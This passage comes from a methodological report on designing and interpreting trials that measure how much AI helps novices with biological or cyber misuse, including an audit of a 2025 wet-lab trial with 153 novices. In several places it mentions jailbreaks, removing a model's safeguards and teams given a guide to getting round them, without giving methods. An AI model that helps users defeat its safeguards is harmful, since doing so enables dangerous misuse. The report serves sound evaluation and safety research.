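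The uplift depends on the outcome chosen. It is 40 percentage points on the first attempt, but 20 points after two attempts and 20 points for a confirmed product. One person in each arm passed the checks on all three days of an attempt but had no detectable product at the end.

None of these differences is good evidence that the AI helped. If the AI had made no difference, random assignment would still have put at least three of the four first-time finishers in the AI arm about a quarter of the time. Staff also offered help to participants who got stuck, for instance with writing another prompt. This probably raised success rates in both arms, and it makes the control arm's result hard to interpret.

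The study's observations were more useful than its counts. In an earlier version, volunteers used a ChatGPT that could see and talk, and it confidently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although some participants found that its long answers slowed them down. A written test would be unlikely to catch an error like the red button because there is no equipment to check the answer against.

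Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not rely on formal significance tests at all, because people vary too much and samples will be too small. They prefer to collect detailed records of what goes wrong and where. That is sensible for a pilot, but watching five people per arm can only suggest how an AI helps or misleads. A government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how often the AI changes whether people succeed. Trials with 150 participants have proved feasible and can collect both kinds of evidence.

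### Five criteria, and a conflict between two of them

Romero-Severson and colleagues drew on this experience to write five criteria for a good task, ranked by importance. Their own task met some of them better than others.

| Criterion | Meaning | How the pilot's task did |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No hazard arises, even from likely mistakes | Well: low-hazard materials, with staff watching |
| Resolving | Few or no people can finish without AI | Poorly: three of five finished within two attempts |
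| Representative | The assumed attacker would need to do something similar, with similar equipment | Partly: a reasonable proxy, but in a fully equipped laboratory |
| Segmented | People can attempt each part even after failing the one before | Poorly: each day depended on the previous one |
| Objective | Results depend little on an observer's judgment | Well: visible growth and an instrument reading |

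Tasks should be resolving because a high success rate in the control arm limits how much uplift a trial can measure. If 60% of the control arm succeeds, uplift in the success rate cannot exceed 40 points, however good the AI is, and if 95% succeeds, it cannot exceed five. But the criterion excludes only tasks that are too easy. The harder attack chains in the RAND trial met it because hardly anyone finished them without AI, but hardly anyone finished them with AI either. A useful task has to be hard for the control arm and within reach of the AI arm.

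A task that leaves room for AI to help may not represent the real work. If most novices can carry out a real attacker's procedure with a search engine, a trial of that procedure will correctly find little uplift. If the researchers swap in a harder procedure so that the AI has room to help, they will find more uplift, but for a different activity. Choosing tasks because people fail them without AI will tend to exaggerate how much AI matters to the attacker's project as a whole.

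Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a task that is both resolving and representative without an immense amount of piloting. They suggest starting with a task that fits the threat and then making it harder by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. Whether each change is acceptable depends on the written description of the target setting. If that setting is someone working alone with second-hand equipment, removing supplies makes the task more realistic, because that person may well lack them. A strict time limit makes it less realistic, since they probably have no deadline. Mislabelling samples would also need to be justified by the description.

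### From written answers to the laboratory bench

Written and computer tasks are safe and easy to score objectively, and researchers can include many of them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used eight sets of such tasks. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, worked through 206 questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks, typically one each, with 13 hours allowed for the longest. The question sets covered many situations but only ten people, which is nearly the reverse of the imbalance Brunswik complained about.

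The trial found a large overall effect, but two parts of it showed no uplift. One of the three coding sub-tasks was so hard that nobody in either arm scored anything, so it couldn't be used to measure uplift. On the 13-hour task, the control arm averaged 58% and the AI arm 53%, which is not a significant difference. The researchers suspect they made this task too easy to start by giving every participant the key scientific paper, which the AI could have helped them find. Someone working on their own would have to find that paper first, so the trial may understate uplift for this kind of project.

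Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to an hour and a half for each question on the virology test, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Even if novices using AI outscored experts in a fair written test, that would not show how well they do in a laboratory. Many of the questions listed possible answers to choose from, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the AI to diagnose, and then carry out the advice by hand, perhaps on a machine the AI has never seen. Some mistakes show up only days later. AISI, which tests models on both knowledge and practical support, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that researchers with doctorates give.

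The one large public laboratory trial, which had 153 novices, is consistent with a gap between how well models answer questions and how much they help people do laboratory work. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet in the trial that summer, novices with access to leading models were no more likely than those without it to complete the full workflow.

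Other evidence is less reassuring. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible virology protocols as those with only the internet, and that AISI tested this capability in a real laboratory. Checking protocols in a laboratory is a stronger test than having experts grade them on paper. AISI also found in internal studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but estimating uplift from this finding requires knowing how many would have succeeded without AI.

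### How steps combine

Real projects usually consist of several steps, all of which have to work. If a person's chance of passing step i is pᵢ, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance at the next, then the chance of completing n steps is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a task has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing the task rises to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. That gain of nine percentage points is close to the ten-point gain at each step, but the completion rate has more than doubled. Someone with results for only one step would see success rise by a sixth and could badly underestimate the effect on the whole task.

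Now suppose the researchers can test only four of the steps, because the fifth is too dangerous or takes too long. They find that completion of those four rises from 13% to 24%, an uplift of 11 points. What this implies for the whole project depends on the missing step:

| Chance at the missing step | Whole project without AI | Whole project with AI | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% without AI, 70% with it | 7.8% | 16.8% | 9.0 points | 2.2 |
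| 5% either way | 0.65% | 1.2% | 0.55 points | 1.9 |
| 5% without AI, 20% with it | 0.65% | 4.8% | 4.2 points | 7.4 |

In the second row, the trial's 11 points overstate the real uplift twentyfold. The ratio of the two success rates is the same as in the trial, but only because the AI makes no difference to the missing step. In the third row, the AI helps most with the missing step, so the trial's ratio of 1.9 is far too low. A team that has to leave out a hard step should therefore say so and give a range of results under different assumptions about that step.

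The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the steps are independent. People who pass the first step are likely to be more careful or capable than those who fail it, and so more likely to pass the second. Multiplying success rates measured across everyone would therefore underestimate how many people finish. The formula also allows only one try per step. With three tries at each, the chance of completing the five steps is 72% without AI and 87% with it, so the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.2, while the absolute gain rises to 15 percentage points.

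### Pass or fail, or step by step

A trial that records how far people got, rather than only whether they finished, gives more information per participant. For the earlier example of five steps, each with a 60% chance of success without AI and 70% with it, the next table gives the number of people needed per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| What the trial records | Average without AI | Average with AI | People per arm |
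|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each person finished all five | 7.8% | 16.8% | 204 |
| Steps passed before the first failure | 1.4 | 1.9 | 146 |
| Steps passed when everyone attempts all five | 3.0 | 3.5 | 71 |

The last row requires segmented tasks. Someone who fails step two gets a correctly prepared starting point for step three, so the trial also collects data on later steps from people who would otherwise have dropped out. Segmenting adds less information if the same people tend to pass or fail every step. It also makes the task less realistic, because outside the trial nobody replaces failed work with a correct version. Segmenting is best for finding out which steps the AI helps with. A separate group that has to do the whole task unaided can show how often people finish.

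*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the report of the 153-novice trial, shows how much a pass/fail score can hide. The AI arm was no more likely to complete the workflow, but when the researchers broke four of its tasks into smaller steps, the AI arm was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. These steps are not independent evidence, because if more people in the AI arm begin a task, that arm will probably be ahead at the next few stages too, even if the AI is no further help. A statistical model of how far each participant got, fitted to each task separately, gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task, which is suggestive but considerably weaker evidence than a lead on 21 of 22 steps would imply.

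Step scores can also make uplift look more important than it is. When the fifth step has a 5% chance of success with or without AI, AI raises the average number of steps passed from 2.45 to 2.85, but the completion rate only from 0.65% to 1.2%. A person who has passed four of the five steps has not produced anything yet. Doubling the chance of success at the hard step from 5% to 10% would double the completion rate but barely change the average number of steps passed. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on such bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

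## Deciding what access, tools, time and help participants get

How hard a task is depends on who else is present, how long people have and what the AI is allowed to do. Changing one of these conditions usually changes the success rate in both arms, but it biases the uplift only if it affects one arm more than the other. If better equipment raises success from 10% to 20% without AI and from 20% to 30% with AI, the uplift is ten percentage points with either set of equipment.

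Two studies from 2024 tested whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack, under nearly opposite conditions. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise in which researchers played attackers. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the trial of biologists and students mentioned earlier. Both studies used models from 2023, so they reveal little about current AI, but they show how much study designs can vary.

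| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 teams of three researchers | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, each working alone |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One supervised session of up to five hours |
| AI | One of two unnamed chatbots, with safeguards on | GPT-4 without browsing or data analysis; the experts had a version that did not refuse |
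| Preparation | A written guide to prompting and to getting round safeguards | Training in prompting, time to practise, and staff to answer questions |
| Task | A full plan for one of four scenarios | Five separate written research tasks |
| Result with AI | 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale | 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students on a ten-point scale |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The RAND figure comes from the 12 main teams, eight with a chatbot and four without. The team scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible.

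The make-up of a team appeared to matter much more than AI access. Mouton and colleagues gave three extra teams one of the scenarios. A team with little experience of biology or chatbots scored 1.25, while a team of experienced chatbot users with the same chatbot scored 5.24, the highest of all. Only four experts graded the top plan, however, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the top team seems to have scored well because it read carefully rather than because it was skilled with the chatbot. When teams differ this much, an experiment with 12 teams can detect only a very large effect of AI.

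In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students, but only the experts had a model without safeguards, which answered every question. The trial therefore can't show whether expertise or the missing safeguards explains the larger gain.

OpenAI suggested several reasons why its results looked more worrying than RAND's, including its use of a model without refusals, a larger sample, different scoring, shorter sessions and individuals instead of teams. The studies differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which differences mattered, or whether chance explains the gap. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, treated both studies more as opportunities to improve later research than as definitive findings.

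### The direction of the error

The table gives the likely error from each condition when a trial departs from the target setting in the usual way.

| Condition | Common in real use | Common in trials | Likely error in measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment | Whatever people can find or afford | Everything the task needs | Too high if shortages would stop both arms; too low if AI is good at getting round shortages |
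| AI tools | Agents that browse, run code and edit files | A chat window | Usually too low |
| Safeguards | Refusals that some people can get round | All on or all off | Too low for skilled misusers if on; too high for ordinary users if off |
| Skill with AI | Anything from none to years of daily use | A short training session | Too low for experienced users; too high for people whom nobody trains |
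| Pay and motive | A career, or a cause | A fixed or hourly payment | Could go either way |
| Time | An hour to several years | A few hours to a few weeks | Too high if AI mainly saves time; too low if its benefits take time to appear |
| Other people | Colleagues, advisers, strangers online | Working alone | Too high if people and AI give the same help; too low if people help each other use AI |

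### Equipment and AI tools

Trials supply equipment because otherwise they would mostly measure who could get it. This leaves the step of obtaining equipment untested. If few people could get the equipment outside the trial, the trial overstates the uplift in percentage points. If AI also helps people get it, the trial understates how many times more likely they are to succeed with AI. Researchers can test that help separately, for example by giving people a limited budget or an incomplete set of tools for a harmless task.

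In office work, the equivalent of equipment is data and software. A coding assistant tested on a small, tidy project may look better or worse than it would on the firm's code, depending on how well it handles a large system shaped by years of undocumented decisions.

The choice of AI tools has a more predictable effect. OpenAI switched off browsing and data analysis for security reasons, and acknowledged that these tools could have made the model considerably more useful. The RAND teams used a custom chat window, and one of their chatbots gave useful material only in small pieces, which seems to have slowed the teams down. An agent can do much of the work itself. In the retest of the cyberattack trial, a coding agent solved in under an hour what people with chatbots failed to finish in eight hours.

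A trial that limits participants to a chat window will usually understate what people can do with current AI on computer work. It should understate this less for work done by hand, where an agent can search and plan but the person still has to use the equipment. A chat window is the right choice if the target group has nothing else, as in a company that bans agents from its systems.

### Safeguards

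One of the RAND chatbots refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet. One team found it "hard to even use as a research assistant". The other chatbot refused less, but a team reported that it sometimes took four or five attempts to get an answer. The study measured what these chatbots added with their safeguards working, which is the right measure only for attackers who are no better than the participants at getting round those safeguards.

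An attacker might find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, or download a model and remove its safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, warns that developers who publish only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. It asks developers to state the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance from the model.

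Switching the safeguards off has the opposite problem, because most people who use the product will encounter refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. A trial of Fable would better match an ordinary user's situation.

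The most informative design has three arms: no AI, AI with safeguards, and AI without them. The extra arm requires more money and participants, but it separates how capable the model is from how well its safeguards work. Suppose the success rates are 10%, 12% and 30%. The model without safeguards adds 20 percentage points, and the safeguards block 18 of them. If a share j of the people of interest could get round the safeguards without losing time, the average uplift would be 2 + 18j points, or eight points if a third of them could.

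Safeguards can also change during a trial. A cybersecurity researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that nominally the same model refused many more requests after an update, which the team could not undo. If this happens halfway through a trial, early and late participants will have used different products. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the model version, but after a year that version may no longer be what people outside the trial use.

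### Skill with AI

Elicitation means using prompts, tools and practice to get the best help a model can give. Some participants are much better at it than others. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. In the 153-novice laboratory trial, two-fifths of the participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image to the model, despite four hours of training.

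The average uplift in a trial depends on its participants' mix of skills. Suppose skilled users gain 20 points from AI and unskilled users gain five. If a fifth of the participants are skilled, the average uplift will be eight points. In a target group where three-fifths are skilled, it would be 14. Researchers can adjust for this difference only if they measure skill before assigning people to arms and recruit enough skilled users to estimate their gain. Randomizing separately within each skill level also prevents one arm from getting most of the skilled users by chance.

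A short practical test, such as finding the mistake in a chatbot's answer, is probably a better measure of skill than asking people how well they use AI. In the RAND study, the team that was most positive about getting the information it needed from its chatbot wrote the worst plan of the 12 main teams.

If only the AI arm gets training, the result combines the effect of the AI with the effect of the training. That combined effect is what a firm wants to know if it would give its staff the same training. Researchers who want the effect of the AI alone should give the control arm equally good training in the tools it has. RAND gave its guide to every team, but the guide was mostly about using AI, so it was little help to the teams without a chatbot.

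### Pay and motive

If paid volunteers try less hard than real users, measured uplift may be too high or too low. A bored volunteer may gain more than a determined person if AI mainly saves effort, because the determined person would have done the work anyway. The volunteer will gain less if AI helps only people who keep asking questions and checking the answers.

A bonus for success should be equally attainable in both arms, because control participants who think they are competing against people with AI may give up. Researchers who can't tell which way motivation biases their result could randomly assign participants within each arm to a small or a large bonus. If uplift is about the same with both, the size of the bonus probably isn't distorting the result much.

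### Deadlines

Suppose 30% of the AI arm and 15% of the control arm have finished a task after four weeks. After eight weeks, the figures are 50% and 45%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by week four | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| Finished by week eight | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

A trial that stops at week four will show that AI doubles the success rate, while one that runs to week eight will show a modest gain that a small sample would probably miss. Both results are correct for their deadlines. If the AI arm progresses steadily between those weeks, it reaches a 45% success rate in week seven, a week before the control arm. By then, the AI is mostly helping people finish sooner rather than enabling people to finish who otherwise could not.

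Saving a week on every project may be worth a lot to a firm. The week-eight figure is more relevant for a lone novice with no deadline, though speed still matters if a slow project gives the person more time to lose interest or get caught.

A short deadline can hide uplift. If a trial ends after one week, nobody in either arm may have finished, and the measured uplift would be zero. It may also be zero if people need weeks to learn how to use the AI. Researchers should record when each person succeeds and report both arms' success rates over the whole period. If both rates are still rising when the trial ends, the final uplift is unknown.

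Working hours and calendar time are different limits. The RAND teams had up to 80 hours per person, spread over seven weeks, so they could read, wait and change their minds. In OpenAI's five-hour sessions, the median time was about three hours, and only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. The larger restriction was that every task had to fit into an afternoon, which excluded projects where people need several days to understand a problem.

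### Colleagues and advisers

Most trials have people work alone, which keeps participants from influencing each other and makes each person a separate observation. Real users often have somebody to ask. Consider a task with these success rates:

| | Working alone | With a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 30% |
| With AI | 20% | 32% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 2 points |

The AI adds ten points for someone working alone but only two for someone with a mentor, because the mentor already gives most of the help the AI could. A trial of people working alone would overstate uplift fivefold for people with mentors. If a share m of the target group has a mentor, the average uplift is 10 − 8m points, or eight points if one person in four has one.

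The bias could also go the other way. If the success rate with both the AI and a mentor were 50% instead of 32%, uplift would be 20 points for people with a mentor. This might happen if the AI produces many good ideas and the mentor can recognize its mistakes.

RAND's suggested team had a strategist, at least one person with relevant biology experience and one with chatbot experience. Teams without AI therefore had some of the expertise that a chatbot might provide. This design suits the study of attackers who have a biologist, but it could understate how much a chatbot would help attackers without one.

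### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied both AI access and teamwork among staff at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The researchers analysed 791 participants (776 in the version first released in 2025). Professionals in research and commercial roles spent a one-day online workshop developing product ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side.

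Several conditions matched ordinary work well. The tasks and supporting data resembled those staff normally worked with, and pairs met over the company's usual video software. Business leaders would see the best ideas, which gave participants a professional reason to try. The researchers chose winners separately within each of the four groups and did not tell participants that the other groups existed, so nobody had reason to feel they were competing against AI.

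Expert judges scored each idea's quality without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how far each group's average quality score was above that of people working alone without AI, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary). It also shows the share of each group's ideas that ranked in the top tenth.

| | Average quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
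| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

AI raised average quality by 0.37 standard deviations for people working alone but by only about 0.15 for pairs, and the gain for pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). This resembles the mentor example. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 40% of the gain for individuals came from help that pairs could use too, and the other 60% from the AI standing in for a colleague. They call this split indicative, and the data support it only weakly. The two gains differ by about 0.23, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.17 for that difference, so chance could plausibly explain it.

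AI raised the share of ideas in the top tenth by 1.9 percentage points for individuals and 5.5 for pairs, although neither gain is statistically significant. A company that develops only its few best ideas might gain more from giving AI to pairs, while one that cares about the average might gain more from giving it to individuals. Leaving out colleagues can therefore make an experiment overstate or understate AI's benefit, depending on the outcome measured.

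The experiment still differed from ordinary work in ways that affect the AI's contribution. Only people with AI got an hour's training in using it and a set of recommended prompts, so the effect includes the training. Everyone had to produce exactly five initial ideas, which removed any advantage from AI's ability to generate many more. The pairs were also random, and colleagues who have worked together for years might use AI differently or need it less.

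### Recent trials by AI companies

AI companies' own trials mostly ask people to write plans or laboratory instructions for misuse, and the companies usually report much less about the conditions than the 2024 studies did. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included trials of planning to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's risk threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues cite this testing as potentially valuable evidence, but say its value is limited if outsiders can't examine the method.

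In April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario. The trials involved 33 biologists with doctorates. In the virology trial, average scores were 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

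A plan can therefore score higher and still fail. Comparisons between model versions also need caution. The newer Opus model did worse than the older one, possibly because it helped less with this task, but differences between the small groups of experts could also explain the result.

The trials by Reflection and Amazon described earlier used different participants, tasks and comparisons, so ranking the models by the uplift each company reports would be a mistake.

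These conditions matter even more when a company's conclusion about a model depends on participants failing. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very specialized expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. According to the review, that conclusion rests mostly on tests in which the model failed to give experts and non-experts good enough judgement, ideas and technical guidance. If those testers had too little time, practice or access to tools, some of the failure came from those limits rather than from the model.

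### Giving both arms every realistic tool

Some critics of restrictive trials propose giving both arms everything a real user would have, including forums, messaging apps and people to email, and withholding only the AI from the control arm. The comparison would remain fair because the AI would still be the only planned difference. It would also measure what AI adds to the help people already have, which is what most decisions depend on.

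The first drawback is that results will vary for reasons unrelated to AI, because some participants will find an excellent adviser, others will get a rude reply, and many will never ask. The effect of AI may also be smaller and therefore harder to detect. In the mentor example, a trial of people working alone needs about 200 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 20%. If everyone has a mentor, the same chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 32% requires about 8,400 per arm. A smaller trial could still show that the uplift is not large, which may be all the decision-maker needs to know.

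Leaks of AI help into the control group are harder to fix, because a participant who posts a question on a forum may get an answer that a stranger copied from a chatbot, without the participant or the researchers knowing. If a quarter of the control group gets the full benefit of AI this way, a true uplift of ten points will appear as 7.5 points, and the trial will need about 1.8 times as many people to detect it. In misuse studies, posting on forums also raises an ethical problem, because participants would be asking strangers for help under false pretences.

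Randomly assigning some participants to get outside help, as the Procter & Gamble experiment did with teamwork, would show how much that help changes the uplift. But estimating that change takes about four times as many participants as estimating an average effect of AI of the same size.

A cheaper compromise is to give both arms the same advisers. The researchers could hire a few specialists, allow each participant a fixed number of questions, and have the specialists answer without AI and keep a record. This prevents participants from getting AI help through the advisers, and the results depend much less on who happens to find a good one. It is less realistic, since a novice working alone can't count on an expert to answer every email. The researchers could also observe a small separate group with no restrictions to measure how often people seek and get outside help. They could then use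 the share who get help to weight the uplift measured with and without an adviser, as in the formula for mentors.

When a firm tests a coding assistant, it is often reasonable to let participants use their colleagues and ordinary tools, because these are already there and removing them would be more trouble. In a misuse trial, hired advisers are usually the better choice, because researchers cannot send participants to question strangers or find out which of the strangers' answers came from a chatbot.

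## A worked assessment of the 2025 wet-lab trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest public experiment on whether AI helps untrained people do hands-on biology, a laboratory trial with 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial found no clear benefit. Some people concluded that the need for laboratory skill is a lasting protection against misuse, while others concluded that the models of the time weren't good enough. Anyone applying the result to newer models, or to people outside the trial, has to decide which interpretation is closer to the truth.

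### How the trial worked

Participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone, without a teacher. Everyone took the AI training before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, so the training cannot explain a difference between the arms.

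The control arm could use search engines, videos, textbooks and published papers, but not AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. The AI arm could use the same websites plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The arms worked in separate rooms, which made it harder for control participants to get AI advice from people in the AI arm.

The trial had five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers treated the middle three as the core tasks, because someone making a virus would have to succeed at all of them. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

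The assessors did not know which participants had access to AI. Participants submitted samples under a code, and staff shuffled the samples from both arms together before testing them. After the last session, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because the original was too demanding for the small amounts of material they had supplied. They did this before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have used the change to favour either.

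The comparison between the arms looks sound, so the trial's internal validity is good. In a survey, four control participants admitted to having used AI and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Similar numbers of people in the AI arm (13) and the control arm (12) left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis kept all of them in their assigned arms. The trial's precision and ecological validity are more doubtful.

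### What the trial found

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Liquid handling | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
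| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The main result depends on the nine people who completed all three core tasks, four in the AI arm and five in the control arm. Two more completions in the AI arm would have put it ahead. A one-sided test gave P = 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well about three-quarters of the time.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable than the first.

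Dropping people based on attendance can unbalance the arms, because attendance came after the random assignment. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes at least one low P value more likely by chance.

Participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (33 days against 39). These averages count people who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days, so the difference reflects both faster work and a higher success rate. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm.

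To get more out of the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. The equivalent estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

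The best guess is a modest benefit, but anything from a slight harm to more than a doubling would fit the data. The researchers added this analysis after low completion rates weakened their planned one. It also generalizes to a "typical" task from a sample of five tasks, which Brunswik would have called a small ecological N.

### Why low completion left little power

The researchers chose the size of the trial using pilot simulations, which gave a much rosier picture than the trial itself.

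| Task | Planned without AI | Observed without AI | Planned with AI | Observed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

If the planned figures had been right, about 75 people per arm would have given a 90% chance of detecting the effect. But DNA assembly and virus production were more than three times as hard for the control arm as the plan assumed. (The researchers write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that cell culture was much easier than they had anticipated, yet their planning figure for the control arm was only two points off.)

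With a control-arm completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to 12.4%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to 17.4%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require a little over 300 people per arm. METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, so a trial four times as large would require substantial money and work, even though most of the costs are fixed.

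Still, the result is evidence against large effects. The 95% interval for the core tasks ends at a gain of 6.9 percentage points, far below the 21.6 points in the plan and below what forecasters had expected when surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. This could give some reassurance to a government worried that mid-2025 chatbots would let a large share of novices complete this work within two months, but it does not rule out a rise from 6% to 12%.

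The order of the tasks probably lowered the completion rate. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and half of the control arm had not done so eight days before the end. Many people therefore had little or no time left for virus production, however capable they were. This also makes the two arms' results on virus production hard to compare, because AI may have raised success partly by helping more people reach that stage.

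The planners were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected it to add 27 points in DNA assembly, where much of the work is choosing and checking sequences on a computer, and only 5 in cell culture, which depends on touch and trained visual judgment. The observed differences were −3 and 14 points, a reversal that any explanation of the trial's result has to account for.

### An audit against the lone novice

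The next table compares the trial's conditions with the situation of the lone novice described earlier. "Too low" means the trial probably understates how much AI would help such a person, and "too high" means it probably overstates that help.

| Condition in the trial | Situation of the lone novice | Likely error in measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Equipped laboratory and all materials supplied | Has to find, buy and set up everything | Unknown |
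| Separate tasks, some of them simplified | Has to join the steps into one project | Unknown |
| No forum posts, messages or email | Can ask strangers, but has to hide the purpose | Probably slightly too high |
| No homework | Can study and use AI at any hour | Unknown |
| Eight weeks | No deadline | Probably too low |
| Hourly pay with a bonus | Acts from a cause, and risks arrest | Unknown |
| Four hours of AI training | May practise for months | Probably too low |
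| General chatbots | May use agents and specialist biology tools | Too low |
| Safety classifiers off | Meets refusals, unless able to get round them | Too high for people who cannot get round them |
| Newer models added midway | Uses whatever is current | Too high for the original models, too low for the newer ones |

Supplying the materials could make the measured uplift too high or too low, depending on how much AI helps people obtain them. The researchers list not testing this stage as a limitation and warn that the results do not show whether participants could set up a working laboratory.

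Separating the tasks has a similarly uncertain effect. Each task in the trial had its own starting materials, so nobody had to work with a flawed product from an earlier task. A person running one long project has to track what earlier steps produced and work out which of them caused a later failure. AI could be very useful for that, or it could compound its own mistakes from one step to the next.

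The ban on homework made the trial better controlled but less realistic. Participants had their assigned tools only during sessions and were not supposed to study the tasks at home, where the control arm could have used a chatbot. Without the ban, control participants might have caught up in the evenings through reading and videos, which would shrink the uplift. But people in the AI arm might also have spent their evenings learning from the AI, and there is no good way to tell which effect would be larger.

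The ban on asking people for help probably matters less for this target setting than for most, because someone planning an attack has to be careful about what to ask anyway.

Participants received an hourly rate and a bonus for completing the protocol. The bonus seems to have rewarded people more for staying to the end than for succeeding, and it kept attendance high, with the average participant attending 37 of the 39 sessions. A stronger motive to succeed could raise or lower the uplift.

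Safety classifiers are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The trial ran with them off, so its result applies to attackers who can bypass them and overstates the help available to everyone else.

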